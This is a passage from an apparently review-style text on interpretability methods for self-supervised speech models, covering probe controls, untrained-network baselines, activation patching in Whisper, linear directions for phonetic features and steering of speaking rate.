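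| Linear | untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Probes on ELMo's layer 1 have higher accuracy than those on layer 2, but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which gives the probe a shortcut to the part-of-speech tag. Speech researchers mostly rank layers by accuracy or correlation alone, so their results could reflect similar shortcuts.

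Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A real probe leaves at least as much uncertainty as an ideal one, so its result is a lower bound on the information, and the best available probe gives the tightest bound. Picking a weaker probe for its selectivity only makes the estimate worse. They add that memorizing words is a normal part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalize it.

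An alternative to control tasks is to compare a model's activations with a simpler function of the same input, such as a fixed vector for each word. In English, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The fixed vectors reduce this to 0.39 bits and multilingual BERT reduces it to 0.23, so BERT's gain over the fixed vectors is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT showed no gain.

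Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their definition. Computation cannot add information, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, a speech waveform contains everything about phones, words and speakers that any layer contains, and the ideal probe on the waveform would be a perfect speech recogniser. Over a whole recording, a later layer can't contain more information than an earlier one, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one. So when a layer curve rises, information has either moved between frames or become easier to extract.

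Claims about layers in speech models are therefore mostly claims about ease of extraction, and a restricted probe makes sense for those. Pimentel and colleagues also want the field to study ease of extraction, but they don't define it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures it as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This counts the effort of fitting the probe as well as its errors. The choice between the two kinds of control may matter less than it seems, since Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz that found them almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

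### Why speech needs different controls

A control task needs something that recurs, so that a probe can memorize it. In text this is the word, but in speech it could be the phone, the speaker or the recording, and the choice matters. Suppose we want to test a probe for voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate) and randomly label each of 39 phones "voiced" or "unvoiced". In a layer where phones are easy to read, a linear probe could probably learn almost any such grouping, so selectivity would be low even if the layer represented voicing well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem in text. Accuracy on its control task fell when the researchers used a random network, so it depended on the activations as well as the probe.

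A control used in a recent text study could be adapted to speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation into another run would lead to the right answer. Copying activations from early positions in the text succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. For speech, one could shuffle labels within each speaker or recording. If a control probe did as well as the real one, the real probe would only have learned which speakers or recordings tend to have which label.

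Many properties, such as accent, are fixed for each speaker. If the same speakers appear in the training and test sets, an accent probe can score well by identifying the speaker instead of detecting the accent. Using different speakers in each set avoids this problem. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) did so in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, where they trained probes for two Mandarin tones on 36 speakers and validated them on four others. Accuracy ranged from 82% in the convolutional layers to 99% in the highest transformer layers.

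Even using different speakers for training and testing didn't guarantee that the probes would work on a new kind of recording. The researchers edited syllables to create a 14-step series in which the pitch contour changed from one tone to the other. When they played these syllables in isolation to a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on Mandarin transcripts, the probes strongly favoured the falling tone whatever the pitch contour. The probes had learned from syllables inside whole utterances, where the activations also contain information about the surrounding sentence.

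Frames cause a subtler leak. A 100-millisecond vowel fills five nearly identical frames. If a researcher assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, most test frames will have a close copy in the training set, and a probe that has only memorized its training data will appear to generalize. Duplicates also make results look more precise than they are. With 10,000 test frames and 90% accuracy, the standard error appears to be 0.3 percentage points, but if the frames come from 2,000 phones, it is closer to 0.7. Splitting by recording avoids the leak, and averaging the frames of each phone removes most of the duplication.

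Averaging over a whole recording discards the order of the sounds, so "pat" and "tap" would give similar averages unless the network had already mixed each sound with its neighbours. It also favours lasting properties, such as the speaker's voice, over brief ones, such as a single consonant.

### How much an untrained network already passes on

A network with random weights still transforms its input consistently, so different sounds usually produce different activations. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, noted that earlier work on phonemes in speech models had not reported results from such a network as a baseline. They tested a speech recogniser with 12 transformer layers and two recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry information from each step to the next. One recurrent network matches spoken captions with images, and the other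 recognises speech.

They compared linear probes with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which usually has no trained parameters. RSA measures how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlates those similarities with the similarities of the inputs' labels. To compute label similarity for two whole utterances, they counted the fewest edits that turn one phoneme sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. "Pat" and "bat" differ by one edit in three phonemes, so their similarity is 0.67. For two single frames, label similarity is 1 if both belong to the same phoneme and 0 otherwise.

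Probing and RSA gave different results on individual frames. In the transformer, the probe decoded phonemes much more accurately after training, whereas RSA correlations were low and barely differed between the trained and untrained networks. In both recurrent networks, even the probe's accuracy differed only slightly. When the researchers averaged activations over whole utterances, both methods clearly separated trained from untrained networks.

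The difference between trained and random recurrent networks may be small because recurrence, even with random weights, combines each frame with the ones just before it, and this local context helps a linear probe identify the phoneme. A random transformer mixes in frames from the whole recording, which doesn't help. Someone who used only the frame-level probe would have concluded that training barely affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

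Chrupała and colleagues recommend utterance-level methods as a complement because they were more sensitive to learning and more consistent with each other. Some of that sensitivity may come from averaging the activations, since in the untrained recurrent networks the averages are close to zero and so uninformative. The utterance-level comparison may therefore overstate what training adds, while the frame-level comparison may understate it. The weak frame-level RSA result isn't good evidence that phonemes are missing from the activations, because correlations with an unbalanced yes-or-no variable tend to be low.

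In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) trained linear probes to tell [l] from [r] in wav2vec 2.0 representations. They used 4,000 recorded words for training and 2,000 for testing, balanced for the speakers' sex and identity. The probes were 90–99% accurate on trained models and 62–71% accurate on untrained ones. Guessing would give 50% if the two sounds are equally common, so the probes can detect some of the distinction even in untrained models, but much more of it in trained ones.

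The training doesn't have to be on speech, though. The 90–99% range includes a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 600 hours of acoustic scenes without speech. To find something specific to speech, the researchers synthesized sounds in 11 steps from [l] to [r] and put a consonant in front. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr", and human listeners tend to hear an ambiguous sound as the one English allows. In a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to transcribe English, the preference switched from "L" to "R" at step 4 after [t] and at step 6 after [s]. The activations showed this bias from about the fourth transformer layer. The bias was weaker in the model trained only on speech without transcripts, and the layer curves showed no clear effect in the untrained or acoustic-scenes models.

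This experiment covers one pair of sounds and two synthetic voices, so the result may not extend to other contrasts. Kirby and colleagues used the same similarity measure on Mandarin tones and found no compensation for the preceding tone in a model trained without transcripts. They did find some compensation when they used probes on the same activations. A probe learns the tone categories from labels, so some of that effect could come from the probe's training.

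### The aspiration study

*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) separated the effects of architecture, training on sound and training on speech more systematically, using three versions of HuBERT: one trained on speech, one on other audio, and one with random weights. The test relies on how English speakers pronounce "p". The "p" in "peak" comes with a puff of air, called aspiration, while the "p" in "speak" has none and sounds much like the "b" in "beak".

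| Word | Aspirated? | Phoneme |
|---|---|---|
| peak | yes | /p/ |
| speak | no | /p/ |
| beak | no | /b/ |

A phonetic probe has to separate "peak" from the other two words, while a phonemic probe has to separate "beak" from the other two. The phonemic probe could rely on a preceding [s], which may still be audible in the first frames of the "p". The researchers prevented this by adding a third class of sounds that also follow an [s], which the probe had to distinguish from the other two classes.

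With the full activations, the transformer layers of both trained networks scored nearly perfectly on both contrasts. The random network did much worse but stayed above chance. Alone, these results would be little evidence that HuBERT's success came from learning from speech.

Martin and colleagues then kept only the few directions in which each network's activations vary most. To choose the number, they used easy tasks a probe should solve, such as telling consonants from vowels, and tasks it should fail, such as identifying the type of a sound four positions away. This left 16 directions for the speech-trained and random networks and 8 for the one trained on other audio. Speech-trained HuBERT now did best. Training on speech therefore seems to make these distinctions more prominent rather than making them available. The comparison with the network trained on other audio is slightly unfair,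 because that network had half as many directions.

Unexpectedly, the random network and the one trained on other audio did better on the phonemic contrast than on the phonetic one, although the phonetic contrast should be closer to the sound. All recordings come from a single speaker, and Martin and colleagues suspect that this person's "b" and the "p" in "speak" may differ more than usual. Using one speaker rules out leaks between voices, but makes it hard to tell whether a result reflects English or just this speaker.

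Text models have a similar baseline problem. In the ELMo results above, untrained layers scored only 0.3 points below the trained second layer. But the untrained layers received ELMo's learned word vectors as input, and a word's identity usually determines its part of speech. An untrained speech model receives only audio, so its baseline depends more on the architecture and on how directly the audio reflects the property being probed.

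### Does Whisper use what a probe can read?

Even a probe that beats all of these baselines shows only that information is available. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) therefore treats probe scores in speech recognisers as a measure of linear accessibility, not as evidence of a causal effect on transcription.

Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the decoder's activations at the end of the transcript, using 400 clips of speech and 400 of other sounds. For the non-speech clips, they focused on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. From layer 10 to layer 28, the probes separated the two groups perfectly. The activations contained information that would have identified the error, yet Whisper had still written the words. However, the speech and non-speech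 clips came from different collections, so the probes may have detected differences in recording conditions. The activations also came from the end of the transcript, so the result doesn't show whether the information was available while Whisper was writing.

Glazer and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict bad transcripts from the activation at the end of each transcript. They used clips that Whisper had transcribed without errors and clips with the highest error rates.

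| Model | LibriSpeech | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.2% | 83.6% |

All four figures come from decoder layer 22. The paper describes 150 good and 200 bad transcripts but calls this a set of 400, split 70/30 into training and test. Nearly all of Whisper's LibriSpeech accuracies are multiples of 1/90 for the test set and 1/210 for the training set, so the experiment probably used 300 clips. If so, layer 22, Whisper's best, classified 84 of 90 test clips correctly, with a 95% margin of error of about five points. Layer 25, at 90.0%, is only three clips behind, so there is no good evidence that layer 22 is special.

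The probe also reached 100% on its training clips in several layers. This is weak evidence, because an activation in this model has 1,280 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of 210 clips, including a random one. The test accuracy is better evidence, and it is well above chance. But LibriSpeech's clean test set has only 40 speakers, so a random split would put most of them in both the probe's training and test sets, and the probe's accuracy could partly come from identifying speakers whom Whisper transcribes badly. Shuffling labels within speakers would test this. The task is also easier than real monitoring because it leaves out transcripts of middling quality. In addition, a high error rate can come from mishearing as well as from hallucination.

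The drop to 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio on LibriSpeech is hard to interpret. Each model had its own set of good and bad transcripts, so the clips differed between probes, and Qwen2-Audio's worst transcripts may have been better than those of other models.

### Interventions on Whisper and Qwen2-Audio

To test what affects the output, Glazer and colleagues changed activations while the models ran. In ablation they set a component's output to zero. In patching they replaced it with the output from another recording, or mixed the two:

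$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{original}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{reference}}$$

Researchers synthesized 700 sentences in which an unlikely word sounds like a likely one, for example "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper output the likely word in 153 sentences and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then patched components with activations from white noise and checked whether this restored the spoken word.

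| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a context error | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored by patching the encoder | 130 | 171 |
| Restored by patching the decoder | 126 | 147 |

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already represents which words are likely in context, contrary to the common view that it processes only sound. Probes for word meaning in the encoder's upper layers support this. But the experiment is weaker causal evidence than its percentages suggest, because the researchers tried every component in both halves of the model and apparently counted a sentence as restored if any one patch worked. In 120 of the 136 restored Whisper sentences, a patch in either half was enough, so the result hardly localizes the effect. Noise may also change a close decision between "lice" and "rice" without removing any contextual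 information. The paper doesn't report how often the same patches turn correct words into wrong ones, which would help settle this.

Their experiment on repetition is more convincing. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, and the researchers collected 102 recordings that tend to cause this. Patching the decoder's cross-attention (the component that draws on the encoder's output) in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and patching a single attention head in layer 18 stopped it in 78.1%. Patching self-attention and feed-forward components had no measurable effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have worked. But the experiment didn't test whether Whisper uses the information that the probes detected, because nobody removed the direction that predicts bad transcripts to see whether Whisper's behaviour changed.

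Glazer and colleagues' "encoder lens" comes closer to comparing what a probe can extract with what the decoder can use. It takes the output of an intermediate encoder layer, skips the remaining layers, applies the encoder's final normalization step, and passes the result to the decoder. With Whisper, layers 0 to 22 mostly gave empty output or punctuation. Somewhat later layers sometimes gave fluent text that matched the recording only at the start. For example, a recording that starts "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Around layer 30, about 60% of the samples ended in repetition. Correct transcripts appeared only in the last two layers. In Qwen2-Audio, the last five layers gave accurate transcripts, while earlier ones often produced "Kids are talking by the door", apparently memorized from training data.

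Probes can distinguish some categories of word meaning in layers 18 to 21 of Whisper's encoder, even though the decoder recovers almost nothing from those layers. Later encoder layers may still use this information. The decoder was trained only on the final layer's output, so it may fail on earlier layers because their output is in a different format.

### Causal tests in text models

Text research has a more direct test of whether a model uses what a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model becomes at its own task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full procedure:

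1. Check that the property is readable.
2. Remove it and measure the model's performance.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that this does less damage.
4. Add the property back and check that performance recovers.

*Amnesic Probing* found that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the property to predict words. But its removal method could delete hundreds of dimensions, so some of the damage to word prediction may have been unrelated to the property. *LEACE* (2023) makes a property undetectable by linear probes with a much smaller change to the model's representations. Erasing parts of speech from BERT this way had a mild effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. The model may therefore not depend on a property most in the layer where probes read it best.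 The same could be true of phones and words in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

Some speech studies have started to combine probes with causal tests. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) first probed wav2vec 2.0 for sounds that change under the influence of their neighbours, then swapped activations between inputs to test which context cues affect the predicted letter. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied language models that accept audio and found that a probe could read prosody from a late layer, but the models' answers only partly reflected it. Adding a vector that points from one prosodic class to the other shifted the answers in the expected direction. This shows that the later layers can respond to the information, but not how much they normally rely on it, which removing the information would test.

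The effect of erasing a property is harder to interpret in speech, because a phone spans several frames and leaves traces in others. If researchers erase information about the phone from one frame, attention can recover it from the next, and a small drop in performance would look like evidence that the model doesn't use phones. A fair test would erase the property from every frame of the recording and compare the drop in performance with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions from those frames.

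## Are speech concepts stored as directions?

A linear probe can detect voicing even if voicing changes the activations for [b] and [z] in very different ways. The linear representation hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that a concept corresponds to one direction, so adding the same vector should change the same property in any activation.

### From word analogies to a general hypothesis

The idea became well known through models like GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that

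$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}$$

In word embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" seemed to be a gender direction that also led from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* with later popularising the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Researchers now use this claim to justify linear probes, SAEs and steering in large language models.

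The original analogy test proved unreliable. Its usual scoring rules out the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word to "king" − "man" + "woman" would usually be "king" itself. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), Linzen argued that high scores can reflect words that are close together anyway, not consistent offsets. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that for plural nouns, picking the nearest neighbour of the starting word gave 70% accuracy, and the vector arithmetic improved on this by only 10%. Scores also depended on the test set, with GloVe scoring 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that researchers should stop using the test, although word vectors may still contain the regularities it was meant to detect.

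The hypothesis has several versions. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false because GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost certain to be true. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim, and whether they mean that the model forms a linear representation or that it uses one.

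### Making [b] from [d], [t] and [p]

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, applied the analogy test to the 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Phones suit such a test because linguists already describe them as combinations of a few features:

| | Made with both lips | Made with the tongue tip |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced | [b] | [d] |
| Unvoiced | [p] | [t] |

If voicing is a direction, the step from [t] to [d] should also lead from [p] to [b]. The test has five steps:

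1. Look up each phone in PanPhon, a database that marks 21 features as present, absent or not applicable.
2. Collect all quadruplets in which the first two phones differ in the same way as the last two. This gave 236 quadruplets from TIMIT, a collection of English recordings, and 468 from VoxAngeles, which covers 95 other languages.
3. Average the activations over the frames of each recorded phone, and compute $r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} + r_{[p]}$.
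4. Measure the cosine between the result and a recording of [b], averaged over 1,000 random draws.
5. Count a success if this average lies between two baselines, with no overlap in their 99% confidence intervals:

$$\cos(r_{[b]}, r_{\text{other}}) < \cos(r_{[b]}, r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} + r_{[p]}) < \cos(r_{[b]}, r'_{[b]})$$

Here $r'_{[b]}$ is a different recording of [b], and $r_{\text{other}}$ is a recording of any other phone. The table shows the share of quadruplets that succeeded. MFCCs are a compact, hand-designed description of the spectrum's shape.

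| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

The three models were trained only on English, and 68% of the quadruplets from other languages contain a phone that English lacks. WavLM's 93% is therefore good evidence that its directions extend to new sounds, but HuBERT's drop shows that this doesn't hold for all speech models. WavLM was trained on more varied speech and a slightly different task, but Choi and colleagues say their results can't isolate the cause of the difference.

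The test is lenient because the result only has to be closer to [b] than an average other phone is. [d] is already similar to [b], so it might pass without any arithmetic, much like the nearest neighbours of plural nouns. A second test in the same paper avoids this problem by measuring whether offsets for the same feature difference resemble each other more than offsets between mismatched phones do. The speech models again beat the spectral baselines, although only 36 of the English quadruplets were usable.

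The MFCC baseline also depends heavily on how the audio is processed. When the researchers cut each phone out of the recording before computing its MFCCs, success rose from 19% to 67% on English and 50% on the other languages. That beats wav2vec 2.0 on both collections and HuBERT on the non-English one. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from normalizing volume over each phone instead of the whole utterance. WavLM clearly outperforms both versions of the baseline, but the success rate of wav2vec 2.0 is weak evidence that its training created these directions. The cosine measure may partly explain wav2vec 2.0's poor result, because all activations in its late layers are so similar that every cosine approaches 1.

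### Turning voicing up and down

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues computed each direction as a difference of means. For voicing this is

$$v_{\text{voicing}} = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{voiced consonants}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{unvoiced consonants})$$

They added $\lambda v$ to the frames of one phone in WavLM's last layer, then turned the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network they had trained to reconstruct audio from these activations. With $\lambda = 1$, the shift equals the average gap between the two groups. For each of eight features, they edited 3,000 utterances with $\lambda$ between −5 and 5 and measured the resulting sound.

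Adding the voicing vector to [b] seemed to make the vocal cords start vibrating earlier, and for large $\lambda$ even before the lips opened. Subtracting it delayed the vibration. The rounding vector lowered the resonances of [i], the vowel in "see", as rounding the lips does, even though English has no vowel that combines [i]'s tongue position with rounded lips. All eight features changed the sound gradually and in the direction that phonetics predicts. Some effects levelled off, for example when the consonant was already voiced. Directions from MFCCs gave almost no control over the sound, even with the better way of cutting phones.

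The gradual change does not show that WavLM represents a continuum between [p] and [b]. A vocoder is a continuous function, so it would turn a straight line between the two into a gradual transition even if WavLM represented them only as separate categories. The rounded [i] is better evidence, because the vocoder was trained on English speech and would have had few such vowels to copy. Since the experiment measures how the vocoder responds to the direction, and not how WavLM does, it is evidence that WavLM forms a linear representation of these features but not that WavLM uses it.

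The directions depend on which phones go into the averages. A vector from a single pair of phones, such as [b] and [p], has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the vector from all phones, probably because most pairs differ in several features. A few hundred recordings of varied phones are enough for an accurate estimate. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a phone recogniser that compares each activation's position along these directions with PanPhon's descriptions of phones. Its performance hardly changed when they cut the training data from 4,620 utterances to 18, less than a minute of speech. But a version of WavLM fine-tuned on the full set did much better on English, with an error score of 7.2 against the recogniser's 22.9. Much of that gap came from finding where phones begin and end, since the recogniser's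 score improved to 11.1 when it was given the true boundaries.

### Several phones in one frame

The analogy test averages all frames of a phone, and averaging could create regularities that no single frame has. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with only the middle frame of each phone and got equal or better results.

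The middle frame also contains information about neighbouring phones. The researchers sorted frames by whether the previous phone was voiced and took the difference of means again. In WavLM's last layer, this "previous phone is voiced" vector is nearly perpendicular to the "current phone is voiced" vector, so one activation can record that [s] follows a voiced sound without making the [s] look voiced. The vectors get shorter for phones further away. The representation of a phone switches from "next" to "current" close to the boundary that human annotators marked.

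This context seems to matter for the directions themselves. Fewer analogies held when Choi and colleagues removed the neighbouring sounds by cutting phones out of the recording before running the speech models.

### Separating the speaker from the phone

If voicing and speaker identity were in separate sets of directions, researchers could remove one without damaging the other. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested this on three recurrent networks that predict upcoming frames. They averaged all frames of each of 40 speakers, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages vary most. These directions span a speaker subspace. Doing the same for 39 phones gives a phone subspace. To remove a direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation $z$, they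 computed

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v$$

The table shows the errors of linear probes on their largest model.

| | Original | Each speaker's average subtracted | Speaker subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker errors | 0.45% | 76.07% | 82.30% |
| Phone errors | 25.18% | 25.19% | 25.37% |

Removing the speaker subspace made speakers much harder to identify and had almost no effect on phones. Speaker errors stayed below the 97.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers, so some information about the speaker remains. Subtracting each speaker's average produced most of the same effect, which suggests that this model represents the speaker largely as a constant offset on every frame. The method also works on new voices, as a subspace from 251 other speakers raised speaker errors to 65.5%. *Eta-WavLM* (2025) similarly reduced speaker information in WavLM with a linear equation.

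Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of organization, because random directions in a large space are also nearly orthogonal. In the largest model, the leading speaker directions had an average similarity of 0.13 with their closest phone directions. The closest of 39 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.1. But real activations often vary mostly along a few directions, which makes overlap more likely. In an untrained version of the same network, the top two speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned, according to *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*.

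That study introduced a better measure, cumulative residual variance. It removes the speaker directions one at a time, strongest first, and records how much of the variation between phones is left. Suppose 75% of that variation lies along one direction. If a speaker direction coincides with it, removing that speaker direction leaves 25% of the variation. If the speaker direction is orthogonal to all phone directions, removing it leaves 100%. The score is the area under the curve of remaining phone variation against removed speaker variation, and a score of 1 means the speaker and phone directions are fully orthogonal.

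All six trained models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, scored high on subspace orthogonality. Untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, so part of the effect may come from the architecture. Layers with more orthogonal subspaces tended to have more accurate phone probes, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the transformers. Probe accuracy correlated even more strongly with how evenly the phone averages spread over the available directions (0.69 to 0.90 in the trained models).

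### Tone and training language

Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, applied the same measure to wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. They tested each model on all four languages and Thai. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, a syllable's pitch pattern (its tone) can change a word's meaning.

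The subspaces for phones, tones and speakers were largely orthogonal in every combination. Tones and speakers overlapped somewhat more than phones and speakers, which makes sense because tone and speaker both affect pitch. The training language made little difference, so the separation isn't limited to English models.

The language of the test recordings mattered more. Phones and tones were most separate in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai. This order fits Gubian and colleagues' suggestion that models put independent properties in orthogonal subspaces. For consonants at the end of a syllable, the statistical dependence between phone and tone, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai. But three languages would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The way the subspaces are measured could also produce this pattern.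 If a phone mostly occurs with one tone, its average activation includes the effect of that tone, so the measured subspaces overlap even if the model keeps phone and tone apart.

### Steering the speaking rate

Steering, which means adding a vector to activations while a model runs, can test whether a model responds to a direction. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, did this in three text-to-speech systems that generate audio token by token. They took 500 recordings, made a faster and a slower copy of each without changing the pitch, and ran all versions through the systems. The direction $\hat v$ is the difference between the average fast and average slow activation, scaled to length 1. An activation's position on this axis is

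$$s(h) = (h - c)^\top \hat v$$

where $c$ is the average activation at normal speed. With $\Delta$ as half the distance between fast and slow, they compared two ways of steering to strength $k$:

$$\text{adding: } h + k\Delta\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{clamping: } h + (k\Delta - s(h))\,\hat v$$

If the target is −2 steps and the activation is already at −1.5, adding −2 moves it to −3.5, while clamping moves it to −2. Each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so repeated additions can build up. The table gives word error rates when steering strongly towards slow speech ($k = -2$).

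| System | Not steered | Adding | Clamping | Words per second, before and after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.6% | 86.1% | 8.6% | 3.54 → 2.14 |
| MOSS-TTS | 13.5% | 40.6% | 9.1% | 3.48 → 2.05 |
| CosyVoice2 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 16.2% | 3.44 → 2.46 |

For moderate changes in speed, adding often worked about as well as clamping, and it worked better for speeding up CosyVoice2. In a listening test, people preferred clamped speech from Qwen3-TTS to artificially stretched audio in 48.2% of 800 comparisons and preferred the stretched audio in 40.8%.

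Probes could distinguish fast from slow speech almost perfectly at nearly every layer, but clamping changed the speed only in a band of middle layers, so probe accuracy did not predict where steering would work. The direction also depends on the data used to find it. When Verdini and colleagues used naturally fast and slow recordings with different words, the gap between the averages was six times smaller.

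### Directions in text and image models

The speech results resemble those from text models. In language models, too, linear probes and steering usually work best in middle layers, although the main theoretical arguments for linear representations apply only to the last layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift across layers and that their effects may level off, as the voicing vector's did. In speech, the best layer depends on the test. The last layer of HuBERT and WavLM does best on the analogy test, intermediate layers usually do best when offsets are compared, and steering works in the middle of a different kind of model.

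Probe results also depend on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black or white" were only 62–75% accurate but probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%. PanPhon's features could likewise be a good or bad match for what speech models learn, and Choi and colleagues tested no other feature system.

Text models also tend to represent a relation linearly if its words often occur together in the training data. Some models represent the relation between countries and capitals linearly, but not the one between companies and their chief executives. Voicing and rounding are common in any speech and combine with many other features, so they may be unusually easy to represent linearly, whatever the modality.

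The survey has less evidence for image models. Linear decoders can predict properties such as an object's size or position from late layers of two image classifiers better than chance. The survey also lists a counterexample, handwritten digits in the vision model DINOv2. Some features seem to be stored as directions across modalities, but no study here applies the same test to speech, text and images.

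### Are measurable features better evidence?

Speech has an advantage over text for testing the hypothesis because researchers can measure many of its features in the sound, such as when voicing starts and how many words are spoken per second. There is no comparable way to measure how far "king" has moved towards "queen" at $\lambda = 0.5$. Researchers can also change the speed of a recording while keeping its words, voice and pitch, whereas replacing "king" with "queen" changes more than gender.

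Resonances and tempo are measurable, but they are already present in the input, so a direction for them may partly reflect the physics of sound rather than anything the model learned. This is less likely for the phonological vectors, because MFCC directions failed to control the sound. The measurements show only that a property keeps rising with $\lambda$, which would also be true along many curved paths.

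Emotion in speech is closer to the semantic case, and its evidence is harder to judge. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) uses the same method, subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for an emotion. *CoCoEmo* (2026) found that stronger steering moved synthesized speech closer to the intended emotion, even when the text suggested a different one. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) added a control in a model that can listen and speak at the same time. Four random vectors of the same length left the emotion almost unchanged, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. But the emotion directions also made the speech harder to understand, and another neural network assigned the emotion scores. Speaking rate is better evidence because researchers can measure it by counting words and, with clamping,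 change it while keeping most of the words intelligible.

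## How can one find out what a unit in a speech model responds to?

Feature visualization starts from a unit in the model, whereas probes and steering directions start from a property that a researcher has chosen, such as voicing. A unit here is a single number in a layer's activations, such as a neuron in a transformer or a channel in a convolutional network. All examples in this section are natural recordings, images and sentences, rather than inputs that researchers synthesize to excite a unit.

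### From a dataset to a label

For a speech model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run a dataset through the model and record the unit's activation at every frame.
2. Rank the clips by the unit's highest activation.
3. Cut a short piece of audio around the frame where that activation occurred.
4. Listen to the top 10 or 20 pieces and describe what they share.

The cut matters because a two-second clip contains about five words, and the unit may fire on only a few frames of one of them. Someone who hears the whole clip may notice the topic or the voice and miss the consonant that the unit responds to. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes the same problem in images. Many of the pictures that most activate one unit show clocks, so the unit could be mistaken for a clock detector, although it responds to curves.

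A single 20-millisecond frame sounds like a click, so the audio clip has to be longer than the frame. *AudioSAE* used one-second windows centred on the active frame. Even a well-placed clip can leave out the sound that activated the unit, because attention lets sounds elsewhere in the recording affect a frame.

Listening is also slow, because a person has to play the clips one after another. Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, has 1,536 neurons in the feed-forward part of each encoder layer. Playing ten two-second clips for each neuron in one layer takes eight and a half hours, without replays.

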